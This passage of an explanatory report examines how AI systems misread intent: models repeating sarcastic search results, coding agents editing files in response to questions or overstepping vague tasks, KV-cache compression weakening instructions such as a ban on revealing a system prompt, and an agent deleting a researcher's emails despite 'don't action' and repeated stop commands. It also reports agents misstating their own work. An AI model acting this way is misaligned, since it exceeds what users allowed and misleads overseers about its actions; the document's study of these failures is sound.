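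In the run with correct labels, the models no longer had to detect the sarcasm themselves, yet their average accuracy in the hardest condition rose only from 39.7% to 40.9%. This was still well below their 45.6% on the original passages with the same warning. Better sarcasm detection alone would therefore have helped little.

Reichman, Avsian and Heck (2025), in a follow-up also called *Reading with Intent*, tried removing the tone instead. They trained a model to change the emotional tone of a text while keeping its content, and used it to make the passages neutral before four of the earlier models read them. When the sarcastic passages were true, average accuracy was 2.8 points higher than with the warning and labels alone. When some were false, the average changed by less than half a point.

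This partly fills the gap in the first study by showing how models perform when false passages have a neutral tone. On average they did about as well as with the sarcastic versions, which suggests that the sarcasm neither misled the models nor helped them spot the false passages. Results again varied by model. When researchers placed the false passages by hand, the largest Llama 2 model scored 4.5 points higher with the neutral versions than with the sarcastic ones, while the smallest scored 3.1 points lower.

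Neutral rewriting could do harm outside the experiment. For example, a neutral version of "Great, let's just delete the whole inbox" might be "Delete the whole inbox", which removes the evidence that the manager was joking. Such a rewrite would lose information even if it were no shorter than the original.

All of these models are old, so the accuracy figures are not estimates for systems in use in 2026. The first study used Llama 2, Mistral, Phi-3 and Qwen2 models, some of them very small, and the follow-up used only Llama 2 and Qwen2. Newer models may be much better at rejecting an implausible source. In the opera stories that Guo and colleagues used, newer models usually identified what a speaker really thought, though the researchers had asked them directly.

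The sarcasm was also easy to spot. The classifier that supplied the labels identified the generated passages correctly 96.9% of the time, against 66.9% for real Reddit comments. Reichman and colleagues acknowledge this but point out that accuracy still fell with the easy sarcasm.

### Finding, reading and repeating a joke

The glue answer involved three failures. The search system selected a joke as a source, the model did not detect the joking tone, and the feature presented a stranger's suggestion as advice. Avoiding any one of these failures could have prevented the harm.

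Retrieval can fail by selecting a poor source before a language model reads anything. Reichman and colleagues measured this by adding nearly a million false, sarcastic passages to the collection being searched. These passages made up 4.5% of the enlarged collection but 9.7% to 16.2% of top-ranked results, depending on the retriever. The researchers describe sarcastic text as over-represented, but tone may not be the reason. Every added passage was a rewrite of one that a retriever had already matched to a test question, so the additions were more relevant than the average passage in the collection. Adding neutral rewrites of the same passages would make the comparison fairer.

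Sarcasm tests try to measure whether a model misses the tone. To test for that here, a researcher would give the model Fucksmith's post directly, without a search, and ask whether he meant it. If the model calls the post a joke but still recommends glue when asked the cooking question, the problem is how it uses the source, as mostly seems to have been the case in the run with correct labels.

Some forum users sincerely recommend dangerous things, and a model that reads their tone correctly would still be wrong to repeat the recommendation as advice. A list of search results leaves more of this judgement to the reader, who can see that the suggestion comes from a user called Fucksmith. An overview also links to its sources, but it presents the claim as part of Google's own answer, so a reader may not think to check who made it.

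### Sarcastic commands to an agent

*Sarc7* warns of overreactions such as obeying a sarcastic command, but the models it tested only labelled or wrote lines of dialogue and had no tools or task to carry out. In the AI Overviews incidents and the *Reading with Intent* experiments, the model only wrote an answer, so it could repeat a joke but not act on it. None of this work documents an agent carrying out a user's sarcastic instruction, so the deleted inbox remains a plausible but undemonstrated risk.

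The search evidence doesn't show how large that risk is. A search model should be free to ignore a web page, which has no authority over it. The manager has authority over her agent, and its developers have trained it to do what she asks, so it may be more likely to act on her words than on a stranger's post. In this respect, a sarcastic command is closer to a question that a coding agent takes as an order. But an agent may know things that make the joke clear, such as that she needed a message from the same inbox an hour earlier.

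A direct test would give an agent the joking and sincere versions of the inbox message in a simulated mailbox, and count deletions and requests for confirmation for each. An agent that never deletes anything would pass the joking half, so an agent should get credit only if it also carries out the sincere request, with or without asking first.

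## Coding agents that take a question as an order

A coding agent can read and edit the files of a software project and run commands on the developer's computer. Sometimes it responds to a developer's question by changing the code. In one logged session, a developer asked, "why is slide 2 showing landscape". The agent switched the presentation to a 4:3 format, reported the problem fixed and briefly explained the cause. But the developer replied, "i want the whole presentation 16:9 landscape".

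Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe this exchange in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, a study of 20,574 sessions from 1,639 repositories (online folders that hold a project's code). Most sessions come from chat histories that developers published between September 2024 and April 2026. Another 5,785 come from *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026), a collection from developers who agreed to automatic logging. The developers used agents in code editors or in terminals, where people type commands.

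### Finding failures through developers' objections

Tang and colleagues counted a failure only when the developer later corrected the agent or objected in the chat, because a log doesn't show what a developer privately wanted. A language model, GPT-5.4, read each session as a whole, since a complaint may make sense only alongside an earlier instruction. It recorded each failure as an episode, with quotations as evidence.

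This first pass produced 29,896 candidate episodes. In a second pass, GPT-5.4 checked each one against its quotations and kept 16,118, or 53.9%. In many of the rejected episodes, the first pass had flagged an agent for doing something unrequested although the developer had never complained. In others, it had recorded work as not done when the agent might have done it outside the visible chat. Two human annotators reviewed 200 of the remaining episodes and judged 93% of them genuine.

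If a developer asks "could we cache this?" and is pleased when the agent adds a cache, the study counts no failure. That seems right, since the developer may have meant the question as a request. But the study misses cases where a developer undoes an unwanted edit without complaining.

The measured amount of friction depends heavily on how it is defined. Baumann and colleagues report that users pushed back or interrupted in 50% of turns in a later, larger version of *SWE-chat*. Tang and colleagues found about five failure episodes per 100 turns in terminal sessions. An episode can span several turns and requires quoted evidence of an error by the agent, whereas pushback in *SWE-chat* includes any report that something failed. Baumann and colleagues also gave 87.5% of sessions a success score of at least 50 out of 100, so frequent objections don't mean that most sessions fail.

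### Seven forms of failure

GPT-5.4 then labelled each episode by its form, cause, damage and resolution. Two researchers had developed the categories for form and cause by reading samples of episodes and revising the definitions over three rounds.

| Form of failure | What the agent does | Share of episodes |
|---|---|---|
| Constraint violation | Breaks an explicit instruction from the developer | 38.33% |
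| Misread intent | Acts on a wrong interpretation of the request | 26.95% |
| Inaccurate self-reporting | Misstates its own work, for example by claiming success too early | 22.58% |
| Faulty implementation | Attempts the right task but writes incorrect code | 17.82% |
| Wrong diagnosis | Misunderstands the code or the technical problem | 11.56% |
| Overreach | Does something beyond the request | 10.20% |
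| Execution error | Issues a malformed command or runs it in the wrong place | 2.87% |

These percentages are shares of the 16,118 failure episodes. A session can contain several episodes or none, so the 27% for misread intent is not the share of sessions in which agents misread developers. The percentages add up to more than 100% because about 30% of episodes have more than one label.

Of the overreach episodes, 39.29% also count as misread intent, including the one about the slides. The two categories together therefore cover about 33% of episodes, not the 37% you would get by adding them. These percentages are less precise than their decimals suggest. On a sample of 100 episodes, GPT-5.4's labels for the form of failure matched the experts' agreed labels 84% of the time, and the two experts had initially agreed on 79%.

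### Questions that led to edits

Tang and colleagues identify two recurring patterns within overreach. In one, the agent treats a discussion question or a request for an explanation as permission to change code. In the other, it expands a narrow task, for instance by adding infrastructure that nobody requested. Tang and colleagues don't report how many episodes fit each pattern, and agents may also have acted on questions in episodes labelled only as misread intent. The 10.20% therefore doesn't measure how often agents take questions as orders.

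The agent could reasonably have read the question about the slides as a complaint, since someone who asks why a program keeps crashing usually wants it to stop. But it wrongly guessed that the landscape format was the problem. If the agent had just explained the cause, the developer could have corrected it without any change to the file. The edit also didn't match the agent's description of it as "4:3 portrait", because a 4:3 slide is wider than it is tall.

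A second example shows why agents can't simply refuse to act on questions. A developer with a page of internet memes asked, "could we paginate?" The agent added infinite scroll, which loads more items as the user moves down, and the developer then asked how to get to the next page. The question was probably a polite request, like "Could you close the door?", and the developer did not object to the code change itself. The agent's mistake was choosing the wrong kind of pagination. Tang and colleagues label this episode misread intent but not overreach.

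Developers often want only an answer. In *SWE-chat*, the most common specific purpose of a message was understanding existing code or its behaviour, at 18.2%. An agent therefore often has to distinguish questions from requests for action in ordinary work.

### What the failures cost

In 90.50% of episodes, the developer lost effort or trust but the agent did not damage the project. Another 8.44% involved damage that was easy to reverse, including the slides. Only 11 episodes, or 0.07%, involved damage that was hard to reverse, mostly because agents crossed explicit limits, for example by finalising a software release without confirmation.

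The finding that severe damage was rare is more reliable than the exact figure of 90.50%. GPT-5.4's damage labels matched the experts' in only 64% of the sample. When Tang and colleagues repeated the whole analysis on 500 sessions with another model, Claude Opus 4.8, the two models' damage labels differed mainly on whether an episode had wasted effort or caused easily reversed damage.

Only 9.33% of episodes have a resolution visible in the logs. In 91.49% of those, the agent fixed the problem after the developer objected, which amounts to about 8.5% of all episodes. In another 5.52% the developer took over, and in 2.99% the agent corrected itself. The share fixed after an objection is high partly because the study finds failures by looking for objections. An agent that reversed an unrequested edit before anyone complained would usually not appear in the data, so the study can't show how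 often agents catch their own mistakes.

The failure rate per turn fell between February 2025 and April 2026. Overreach became a smaller share of the episodes, while constraint violations and inaccurate self-reports became larger shares. Misread intent showed no clear trend within either editor or terminal sessions.

Better agents and a change in who was using them may each explain some of this decline. Terminal sessions became more common later in the period, and they had 5.1 failures per 100 turns, compared with 13.2 in editors. Tang and colleagues checked the changes in shares separately for the two settings but report the falling overall rate only for both together. Within terminal sessions, the decline in overreach's share was not statistically significant.

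### A test made only of questions

A controlled test by Lim and Neo (2026), *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, gives a better idea of how often agents act on questions. They took 100 real sessions from *SWE-chat*, cut each one partway through, and had a language model continue it in the role of the developer. In one scenario, this simulated developer asked how something could work or why the agent had done it a certain way, but never requested a change. The model then checked whether the agent had created, edited or deleted any files.

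Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, did so in 31 of the 100 sessions, DeepSeek V4 Pro in 15 and GPT-5.6 Terra in 6. When the simulated developer asked how feasible a change would be, DeepSeek replied, "It's fully feasible — I've implemented it locally." In another session, the developer asked Kimi why it had chosen a silent fallback over stopping the run, and whether its approach would create a duplicate task. Kimi agreed with both criticisms, edited three files and made an additional change nobody had asked for.

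The counts include harmless edits. A human reviewer checked ten sessions and disagreed with the model's verdict on three, where the agent had changed only comments or documents, not how the program behaved. After weighting the sample, Lim and Neo estimate that the reviewer would have confirmed about 55% of the flagged sessions. Ten sessions are too few to correct the counts, but Kimi probably changed working code in well under 31 of the 100. Lim and Neo keep the higher counts because their rule covers any edited file.

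No real developer was there to object, either. Some questions were criticisms of the code, such as "is there a better way to implement this feature?", and some developers would have welcomed an immediate fix. Lim and Neo also chose sessions in which the agent had written all the committed code, so the earlier messages contained plenty of precedent for editing.

### UnderSpecBench

Requests in real sessions differ in many ways at once, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of unclear wording. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces UnderSpecBench, a benchmark designed to isolate that effect. It covers 69 kinds of software deployment and maintenance task, such as deleting an old branch (a separate line of work on the code). Each task is worded in 32 ways, which gives 2,208 prompts. The files, the tools and the one action that counts as correct stay the same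 across all 32 wordings.

The wordings combine four levels of clarity about the intended action, four levels of certainty about its target, and two levels of possible harm. Wordings with the most certain target give the object's full, unique name, while vaguer ones use a phrase such as "the old one", which fits several objects. The more dangerous wordings place the task on a shared or live system, where a mistake would affect other people and be hard to undo.

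In an invented version of the branch task, the clear instruction might be "Delete the branch test-login", and the vague one "Delete the old one" in a project with three old branches. The user means the same branch both times, but the vague wording doesn't identify it. An agent could guess correctly by luck, but it should ask which branch to delete.

Ji and colleagues let the agents act without confirmation, and a program compared the system before and after each run. A run was a safe success if the agent performed only the intended action. It was an overstep if the agent changed the wrong object or did more than the task needed.

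| Agent software and model | Safe success | Overstep | Asked the user | Overstep as a share of runs with an action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCode with Claude Haiku 4.5 | 19.8% | 27.9% | 38.3% | 58% |
| Claude Code with Claude Haiku 4.5 | 21.4% | 27.0% | 44.5% | 56% |
| OpenCode with Codex-5.1-mini | 25.3% | 32.2% | 10.5% | 56% |
| Codex with Codex-5.1-mini | 15.5% | 32.6% | 31.8% | 68% |
| OpenCode with DeepSeek-v4 | 36.8% | 46.3% | 1.7% | 56% |

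Agents crossed at least one boundary in 27.0–46.3% of all runs. The range in the paper's summary, 55.8–67.8%, is higher because it covers only runs in which the agents acted. DeepSeek-v4 had both the most safe successes and the most oversteps because it acted far more often than the other models.

An unclear target did the most harm. In runs where the agent acted, the share of safe successes fell from 67.9% with a unique name to 8.6% with the vaguest reference. Some of that fall is inevitable, since an agent that picks among several matching objects will often pick the wrong one. It is more telling that agents still acted in 59.5% of runs with the vaguest reference, compared with 70.9% with a unique name. They also acted almost as often when the possible harm was high (64.0% of runs) as when it was low (65.5%).

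Agents asked more questions as the target became less certain, but not consistently as the intended action became less clear. With Haiku in Claude Code, the share of runs in which the agent asked a question rose from 30.2% to 63.1% over the first three levels of unclear intent, then fell to 49.6% at the fourth. Ji and colleagues suggest that a missing target gives the agent an obvious question to ask, such as which branch to delete, while a vague intention does not. Whether a developer wants an explanation or an edit is also a question of intent, so agents may be less likely to ask about it.

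Every prompt in UnderSpecBench requests an action, so the benchmark tests how agents respond to vague orders rather than to questions. The models it tested are small or older, so their scores are not estimates for the strongest agents now in use.

### Rival explanations

Tang and colleagues could not determine the cause of 26.85% of their episodes. Another 36.49% are labelled "instruction-following failure", meaning that the agent disregarded a clear instruction and no more specific reason was visible in the log. Of the overreach episodes, 66.99% have the cause label "scope overreach", which means little more than that the agent knew what the developer wanted and did extra work. Cause labels were also less reliable than labels for the form of failure, and matched the experts' labels in 72% of the sample.

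Ambiguous requests are the best-supported specific cause of misread intent. They account for 44.10% of misread-intent episodes, but only 15.36% of all episodes. *Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya et al., 2026) found that models struggle to tell complete instructions from incomplete ones, and that their results improved by up to 74% when they got the missing information from the user.

An ambiguous request leaves an agent to guess or ask, and some models seem readier to guess than others. With the same UnderSpecBench prompts and the same software, Haiku asked the user in 38.3% of runs and DeepSeek-v4 in 1.7%. One likely reason, as Ji and colleagues argue, is that training rewards finished tasks more than well-timed questions. Lim and Neo note that Moonshot AI has reported "excessive proactiveness" in its own model, Kimi K3, and suspects that training on long tasks caused it.

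A tendency to act can also come from the system prompt, the standing instructions that an agent's software gives the model. OpenAI's cheat sheet for coding with GPT-5 includes a sample prompt that tells the agent not to ask for clarification, but to choose the most reasonable assumption, proceed and document it. The Decoder reports that the company's guide to GPT-5.1 recommends the prompt "be extremely biased for action" for longer tasks. Such instructions may lead an agent to edit a file in response to a question. *SWE-chat* doesn't include the original system prompts, so this remains a possible cause of the behaviour in its logs. Lim and Neo gave all three models nearly identical system prompts, which asked for the smallest change that would fulfil the request. The difference between 31 sessions and 6 therefore probably comes from the models, although the simulated developer's questions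 varied from run to run.

The software around the model also affects how often agents exceed their permitted scope. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave agents harmless tasks and recorded actions outside that scope. The rate for Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranged from 1.1% to 27.7% depending on the agent software, and was lowest in OpenHands, which asks before continuing. *SNARE* (2026) reports an 11.9-fold difference between combinations of agent and model, and an overall rate of 19.51% in 10,000 runs. Its method deliberately directs more runs to the scenarios most likely to cause trouble, so the overall rate is not an estimate for everyday use.

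Lost context is a weaker explanation for edits made in response to a question, because the question is normally the latest message. In Lim and Neo's test, the agent had that message in full, along with the session up to the cut. Tang and colleagues give lost context as a cause in 4.30% of episodes, but they use the label whenever an agent contradicts something earlier in the conversation, even if the agent still had the text. Lost context could still matter if an earlier "don't change anything yet" had disappeared, but showing that requires a record of what the software kept, as in a separate analysis of instructions that summaries drop from *SWE-chat* sessions.

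A model might also be using a surface shortcut, having learned that a message mentioning a fault in the code is usually followed by a fix, whether or not the message is a question. Session logs alone can't establish this, because a model could make the same edit after recognising the question and deciding that the developer would want a fix anyway. One of Lim and Neo's sessions fits the second explanation. When asked about a better way to handle software builds, Kimi wrote in its reasoning, "This is a question, but it might be inviting a solution". It considered that the user probably wanted an explanation or a list of options, and then edited the file. This is a single session, and a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reached its decision.

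Qu and colleagues come closest to claiming that the agent relies on a surface cue. When they removed only the statement of permitted scope from the prompt, Claude Code's rate of out-of-scope actions rose from 0.0% to 17.1%. They conclude that the agent had been matching the statement's text instead of working out the limits. But an agent that understood and obeyed the statement would produce the same result.

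A better test for questions would keep the wording the same and change what the developer wants. For example, researchers could ask "why is slide 2 showing landscape" in two sessions, one where the developer has asked for portrait slides throughout and one where the developer has asked for landscape. Changing the slide to portrait would be understandable in the first session and clearly wrong in the second. An agent that did so in both would be ignoring the developer's stated preference, and varying the wording could then show whether a particular phrase had triggered the edit.

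## Instructions that weaken when the model's cache is compressed

Compression is unlikely to remove a question that a coding agent has just received. It is more likely to affect a much earlier instruction, such as "do not delete anything until I confirm", because the software that runs the model may since have discarded part of that instruction from the KV cache, which stores keys and values for earlier tokens. This is the closest real match for the popular idea that a model overlooks words to save computation, though compression mainly saves memory.

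Compressing the cache can save a lot of memory. *VeriCache* (Yao, Shen and colleagues, 2026) estimates that an 80-gigabyte graphics processor running the open model Qwen-32B has room for about 50 simultaneous requests of 2,000 tokens each, but only one of 100,000 tokens.

### How eviction discards a word

Cache eviction deletes the stored keys and values of some tokens. The software scores each token and keeps only the highest-scoring ones, up to a fixed limit. Many methods do this separately in each layer and attention head, so a token's keys and values can be kept in one head and deleted from another.

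For the current query q, an attention unit outputs this weighted average of the stored values vⱼ, where kⱼ are the stored keys:

output(q) = Σⱼ exp(q·kⱼ/√d) vⱼ / Σⱼ exp(q·kⱼ/√d)

After eviction, both sums run only over the tokens that remain, whose weights rise so that they still add up to 1.

In an invented example, the cache holds the five tokens of "Do not delete the inbox" and the budget is three. The software scores each token by its attention weight for the current query. The exponentials are 6, 2, 5, 1 and 6, which add up to 20, so "not" has a weight of 2/20 = 0.10. The software discards "not" and "the". Some steps later, when the agent is deciding whether to call its delete tool, the new query produces the exponentials 2, 10, 4, 1 and 3.

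| | Do | not | delete | the | inbox |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight when the software scores the tokens | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.30 |
| Weight at the later step, full cache | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| Weight at the later step, after eviction | 0.22 | – | 0.44 | – | 0.33 |

Suppose the value of "delete" is +1, the value of "not" is −1 and the others are 0. A positive output favours deleting. The full cache gives 0.20 − 0.50 = −0.30, while the reduced cache gives +0.44.

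In a real model, evicting "not" from the cache rarely removes the negation completely. Since "delete" comes after "not", its stored key and value can carry some information about the negation in every layer after the first. Eviction therefore removes less than deleting "not" from the prompt would. Models also mishandle negation without compression. Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, found that recent models repeated the original answer in 37–71% of cases, for example by answering "Madrid" when asked what is not the capital of Spain. If a model ignores "not" after eviction, that is evidence that eviction caused the error only if the same model obeys the "not" with a full cache.

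### Storing the numbers less precisely

Quantisation keeps every token but stores its numbers with fewer bits. This shrinks the cache roughly in proportion, as the size formula in AWS's *KV Cache Quantization* implies, so going from 16 bits to 4 cuts the memory per token to about a quarter. Evicting three of every four tokens would save the same amount of memory but cause different errors. In the inbox example, if rounding changed the exponential for "not" from 10 to 9, the output would change from −0.30 to −0.26, and the agent would still lean against deleting.

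Rounding can also seriously reduce accuracy. NVIDIA's *FP8 KV Cache* warns of significant accuracy loss with 8-bit storage on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, because the last layer's cache contains very large values. *Rethinking Key-Value Cache Compression Techniques for Large Language Model Serving* (2025) collected test items on which compression sharply lowered a model's score. On the coding items, the score fell from 97.0 to 30.0 with the quantisation method KIVI and to 57.2 with the eviction method H2O. These drops are not typical, because the items were chosen for how much compression hurt them, but they show that compression can do serious harm even when it keeps every token.

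### Instructions that fade at different rates

*The Pitfalls of KV Cache Compression* (Chen, Geh and colleagues, 2025) tests five eviction methods on two open models, Llama3 8B and Qwen2.5 14B. It uses 541 prompts from a version of IFEval, a benchmark of instructions that a program can check, such as which language to answer in. Each method compresses the instructions once, before the model begins its answer. The compression ratio r is the share of cache entries evicted, from 0 (none) to 1 (all).

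Different kinds of instruction weakened at different rates, which an average over all instructions would not show. In prompts with several instructions, Llama3 almost always followed the ones about language when compression was low, but its accuracy on them fell quickly as r rose.

Part of the difference comes from the instructions themselves, since some depend heavily on a few cache entries. Chen and colleagues also blame eviction bias, in which a method discards more of one instruction than of another. To separate the two causes, they ranked the kinds of instruction by accuracy before and after compression. The ranking began to change at lower compression when a prompt contained several instructions than when it contained one, which difficulty alone would not explain.

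They then measured the bias directly with a system prompt that contained a task and a prohibition on revealing the prompt. Compression made the models more likely to leak the prompt. When the prohibition came first, the models still performed the task well at high compression but increasingly broke the prohibition. When the task came first, performance on the task fell quickly under compression.

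| Method | Tokens it keeps | Which part it kept more of |
|---|---|---|
| StreamingLLM | The first four and the most recent | The later one |
| H2O | Those that get the most attention, on average, from later tokens | The later one |
| SnapKV | Those that get the most attention from the last few tokens | The later one |
| TOVA | Those that get the most attention from the last token | The prohibition, in either order |
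| K-Norm | Those with short key vectors, which tend to attract attention | The earlier one, slightly |

StreamingLLM's bias comes from keeping tokens by position, regardless of their content. Suppose a prompt has 100 tokens, with a prohibition in the first 60 and a task in the last 40, and r is 0.5. StreamingLLM keeps the first four tokens and the last 46, so all 40 task tokens survive but only 10 of the 60 in the prohibition do. The explanations for the other methods are more tentative. H2O may favour later text because tokens mostly attend to their neighbours, so those at the end of the prompt attend little to an early instruction.

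The proposed remedy, fair eviction, gives each instruction a share of the budget in proportion to its length. In the 100-token example, it would keep about half of each part. Chen and colleagues scored the remedy by averaging the gain in task accuracy and the reduction in leakage, with a maximum possible score of 1. Over compression ratios from 0.4 to 0.7, fair eviction improved StreamingLLM by 0.22 on Llama3 and 0.18 on Qwen2.5. The other four methods improved by only 0.006 to 0.05.

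Giving each instruction an equal share of the cache is not enough if the software keeps the wrong words. K-Norm was the least biased method, yet the model followed instructions worse with it than with the others. A second remedy, in which engineers list words that the software must keep, helped StreamingLLM almost as much as fair eviction did and helped H2O more than fair eviction did. The listed words were the core of the prohibition, including the word "not". Listing them would have made little difference if the eviction methods had already been keeping them.

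Both remedies require someone to know in advance where the instructions are. That is feasible for a fixed system prompt but hard in a running conversation, which the experiments did not cover. Fair eviction also works badly when a short rule sits beside a long document. At r = 0.9, it would keep two tokens of a 20-token rule. Chen and colleagues discuss adjusting the shares, but someone would still have to decide that the rule matters more than the document.

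### Compressing before the next query is known

In the inbox example, the software discarded "not" because it scored the tokens with one query and the model needed them for another. Haverbeck, Posada-Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *The risk of KV cache compression*, prove how much this ignorance costs. They measure the error of a compressed cache by the expected squared difference in output over the queries q that arrive later:

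error = E_q ‖output_full(q) − output_compressed(q)‖²

They ask how small the best method can keep this worst-case error with a budget of K tokens. If a method has no information about later queries, and attention can sharply single out individual tokens, its guaranteed error rate can't beat random sampling's by more than a constant factor. A method given the probability of each query can do far better. In one construction, the cache holds only 2K tokens, so the software needs to drop half. A method given the queries makes no error, while any method without them must make a substantial error on some queries. If the software had been given the later query about the inbox, it would have kept "not", "delete" and "inbox" and produced an output of −0.35, close to the original −0.30.

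This is a worst-case result for a single attention unit. Real eviction methods may still do better than chance on ordinary text, where recency or past attention may be a decent guide to later queries. Software that compresses a document after the user has asked about it can also use the question to judge what to keep. An agent's standing instruction is a harder case, because it may matter at a tool call 50 steps later that nobody could have predicted.

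The accompanying experiment is too imprecise to show how much this matters in practice. Haverbeck and colleagues tested Qwen3-32B on multiple-choice questions about very long texts. It scored 37.0% with the full cache. At about 95% compression, it scored 34.3% both with SnapKV and with random sampling that keeps the most recent text exact. Each score has a standard error of about 4.6 points, which is larger than the 2.7-point gap.

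### Good average scores and broken tool calls

*AnchorKV* (2026) points out that researchers judge cache compression almost exclusively by accuracy benchmarks. Some of these measures give partial credit, which suits a summary but not an agent's command. If a command to empty a folder has ten tokens and only the one naming the folder is wrong, nine tokens match and F1 (a common measure of overlap) is 0.9, but the agent empties the wrong folder.

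Yao and colleagues compressed the cache of Qwen3-Coder-30B fourfold with KVzip, an eviction method. On a tool-calling test, F1 stayed above 75% of its uncompressed level, but the share of calls with every name and argument correct fell below 10%. On a coding test, hardly any answers were still in a valid format.

Small errors add up over a long answer. At each step, the compressed model gave the full model's token about 98% of its usual probability. Over 250 tokens these ratios multiply, and the chance of producing exactly the full model's text shrinks by a factor of about 400. This may be harmless in a conversational reply, which can be worded many ways, but a program or tool call allows much less variation. These tests did not measure whether the model forgot an instruction, so a tool call may have failed because of a syntax error, such as a misplaced bracket, rather than a forgotten instruction.

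The proposed remedy, VeriCache, uses the compressed cache only to draft a run of tokens, typically 20 to 50. The software then loads the full cache, and the model checks the whole run in one pass. It accepts the tokens before the first mismatch, replaces the mismatched token with the one the full cache gives, and drafts again from there. The final text is the same as with the full cache, apart from small random effects of the hardware.

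Checking a run of drafted tokens is faster than generating them one at a time, and most of them usually pass. With drafts of 30 tokens, Qwen-32B kept about 19 per round and Llama-70B about 23. In the main comparison on long contexts, VeriCache produced 1.9 to 2.7 times as many tokens per second as an uncompressed cache. It needs extra storage because the full cache stays in ordinary memory or on disk. VeriCache also reproduces any mistakes the model would have made with the full cache, such as taking a joke literally.

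### Deleting words before the model reads them

Prompt compression shortens the text itself. In *LLMLingua-2*, a widely known example, Pan, Wu and colleagues (2024) instructed GPT-4 to shorten transcripts of public meetings, in pieces of at most 512 tokens, by removing unimportant words and changing nothing else. A program compared each original with its short version and labelled every word "preserve" or "discard". They then trained a small language model to predict these labels. To shorten a new prompt of N words to a fraction τ of its length, the software keeps the τN words with the highest predicted probability of "preserve", in their original order.

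A shortened prompt is easier to inspect than an evicted cache because anyone can read it and see what is missing. Shortening the prompt also works with commercial models that don't give customers access to the cache.

The training examples can already be missing information. In one example from Pan and colleagues, a city manager recommends two resolutions to join programmes and a third to consent to another matter. GPT-4's version still mentions three resolutions but omits the first programme. The team filtered out examples in which GPT-4 had added too many new words or the labels matched the text badly, but neither filter detects omissions.

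GPT-3.5-Turbo correctly answered 86.9% of questions about the meetings from compressed transcripts averaging 970 tokens, compared with 87.8% from the full transcripts of about 3,000 tokens. That is a small drop given that compression removed about two-thirds of the text. But the score doesn't measure whether hedges survived, because a question such as who proposed a motion can have the same answer with or without a "maybe". Whether the method keeps a user's constraints also needs a separate test.

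### Hedges and sarcasm under cache compression

There appears to be no published test of whether models still recognise sarcasm or hedges after cache compression. The nearest study, *When Keywords Drop but Classifiers Hold* (2026), examines what a model writes rather than how it interprets what it reads. The share of a small model's refusals that contained typical refusal phrases fell from 98.0% to 80.5% when the software evicted all but 30% of the cache. A trained classifier still recognised nearly all of the answers as refusals, so eviction had changed the wording much more than the decision to refuse.

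Whether a hedge survives compression may depend on the method. *Back from the Future* (2026) proposes keeping tokens that are hard to predict from the text after them. That rule might favor a "maybe" at the start of a sentence that reads just as well without it, while a method based on attention could discard the word. Sarcasm is also at risk because the evidence for it is often in another message. In the invented chat about the inbox, StreamingLLM could keep the manager's "let's just delete the whole inbox" and evict the colleague's earlier news about the spam filter. Both examples are guesses based on how the methods work.

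### What services actually use

Quantisation is common. NVIDIA says 8-bit caches are widely used in production and has introduced a 4-bit option. vLLM, an open-source project whose software many companies use to run models, also supports 8-bit caches and reports having to correct large numerical errors in contexts of 100,000 tokens or more.

Some released models have compression built in. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a design that merges the cache entries of several neighbouring tokens into one and attends only to selected merged entries and a short window of recent tokens kept separately. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) adds 4-bit storage and shares entries across layers. These models learn to work with a reduced cache during training, whereas Llama3 had eviction imposed afterwards, so the Llama3 results may not apply to them.

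There is much less evidence that services evict individual tokens. A survey, *Towards Efficient Large Language Model Serving* (2026), calls practical deployment of cache compression a challenge. One obstacle is that serving software stores the cache in blocks of several tokens and cannot free a block until all its tokens have been evicted. *vToken* (2026) adds a layer of software that regroups the surviving tokens so that eviction frees memory.

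The word "eviction" can mislead in technical documentation, where it often means dropping a stored prefix that several requests share, as the discussion of serving systems in *To Keep or Not to Keep* (2026) shows. The software recomputes the prefix when a request needs it, which takes time but loses no words. The companies behind closed commercial models publish little about how they manage their caches, so someone whose instruction a chat service ignored can't tell from the outside whether eviction contributed.

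## The email agent that forgot to wait for approval

Compaction can also drop an instruction from the summary that replaces an agent's history. The best-known possible case involves Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab. In February 2026 she was using OpenClaw, an open-source agent, to tidy her email. In posts that Willison (2026) reproduces, she recalls asking it to "suggest what you would archive or delete, don't action until I tell you to". The agent began deleting emails without asking her.

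### The screenshots and Yue's explanation

Yue published screenshots of her chat with the agent, which show it running commands to search the inbox and clear it out. It labelled one command "Nuclear option", with a comment about trashing everything older than 15 February that wasn't on its list of emails to keep. Over three minutes, Yue asked what it was doing and then wrote "Do not do that", "Stop don't do anything" and "STOP OPENCLAW", but the commands continued. She says she had to run to her Mac mini, which hosted the agent, to stop it.

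Yue says the same request had worked for weeks on a small test inbox, but her real inbox was big enough to trigger compaction, which lost the instruction. The screenshots don't establish this, because they show commands and messages but not the summary that compaction produced. According to OpenClaw's documentation page *Compaction*, the software saves each summary and keeps the full conversation on disk. Yue could therefore have checked the summary, but she doesn't appear to have published it.

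The wide press coverage adds no independent confirmation. Krebs on Security (2026) and Ahmed (2026), in *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'*, both retell Yue's posts. Ahmed reports that the main post had close to 10 million views. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) attributes the account to Yue and lists one news article.

A later exchange seems to contradict her explanation, but it is weak evidence that the agent still had her instruction when it started deleting. Hindustan Times' *Meta AI safety researcher recalls moment OpenClaw agent deleted her emails* reports that she asked the agent whether it remembered that it needed her approval. It replied, "Yes, I remember. And I violated it", and said it had trashed and archived hundreds of emails. Her question repeated the instruction, and a model can easily agree with what a user has just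 told it.

Yue wasn't sure of the full cause. When someone suggested that other instructions had told the agent to be proactive, she said she had deleted all the ones she could find. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* quotes her as adding, "Maybe I missed something, that's the part I haven't figured out yet."

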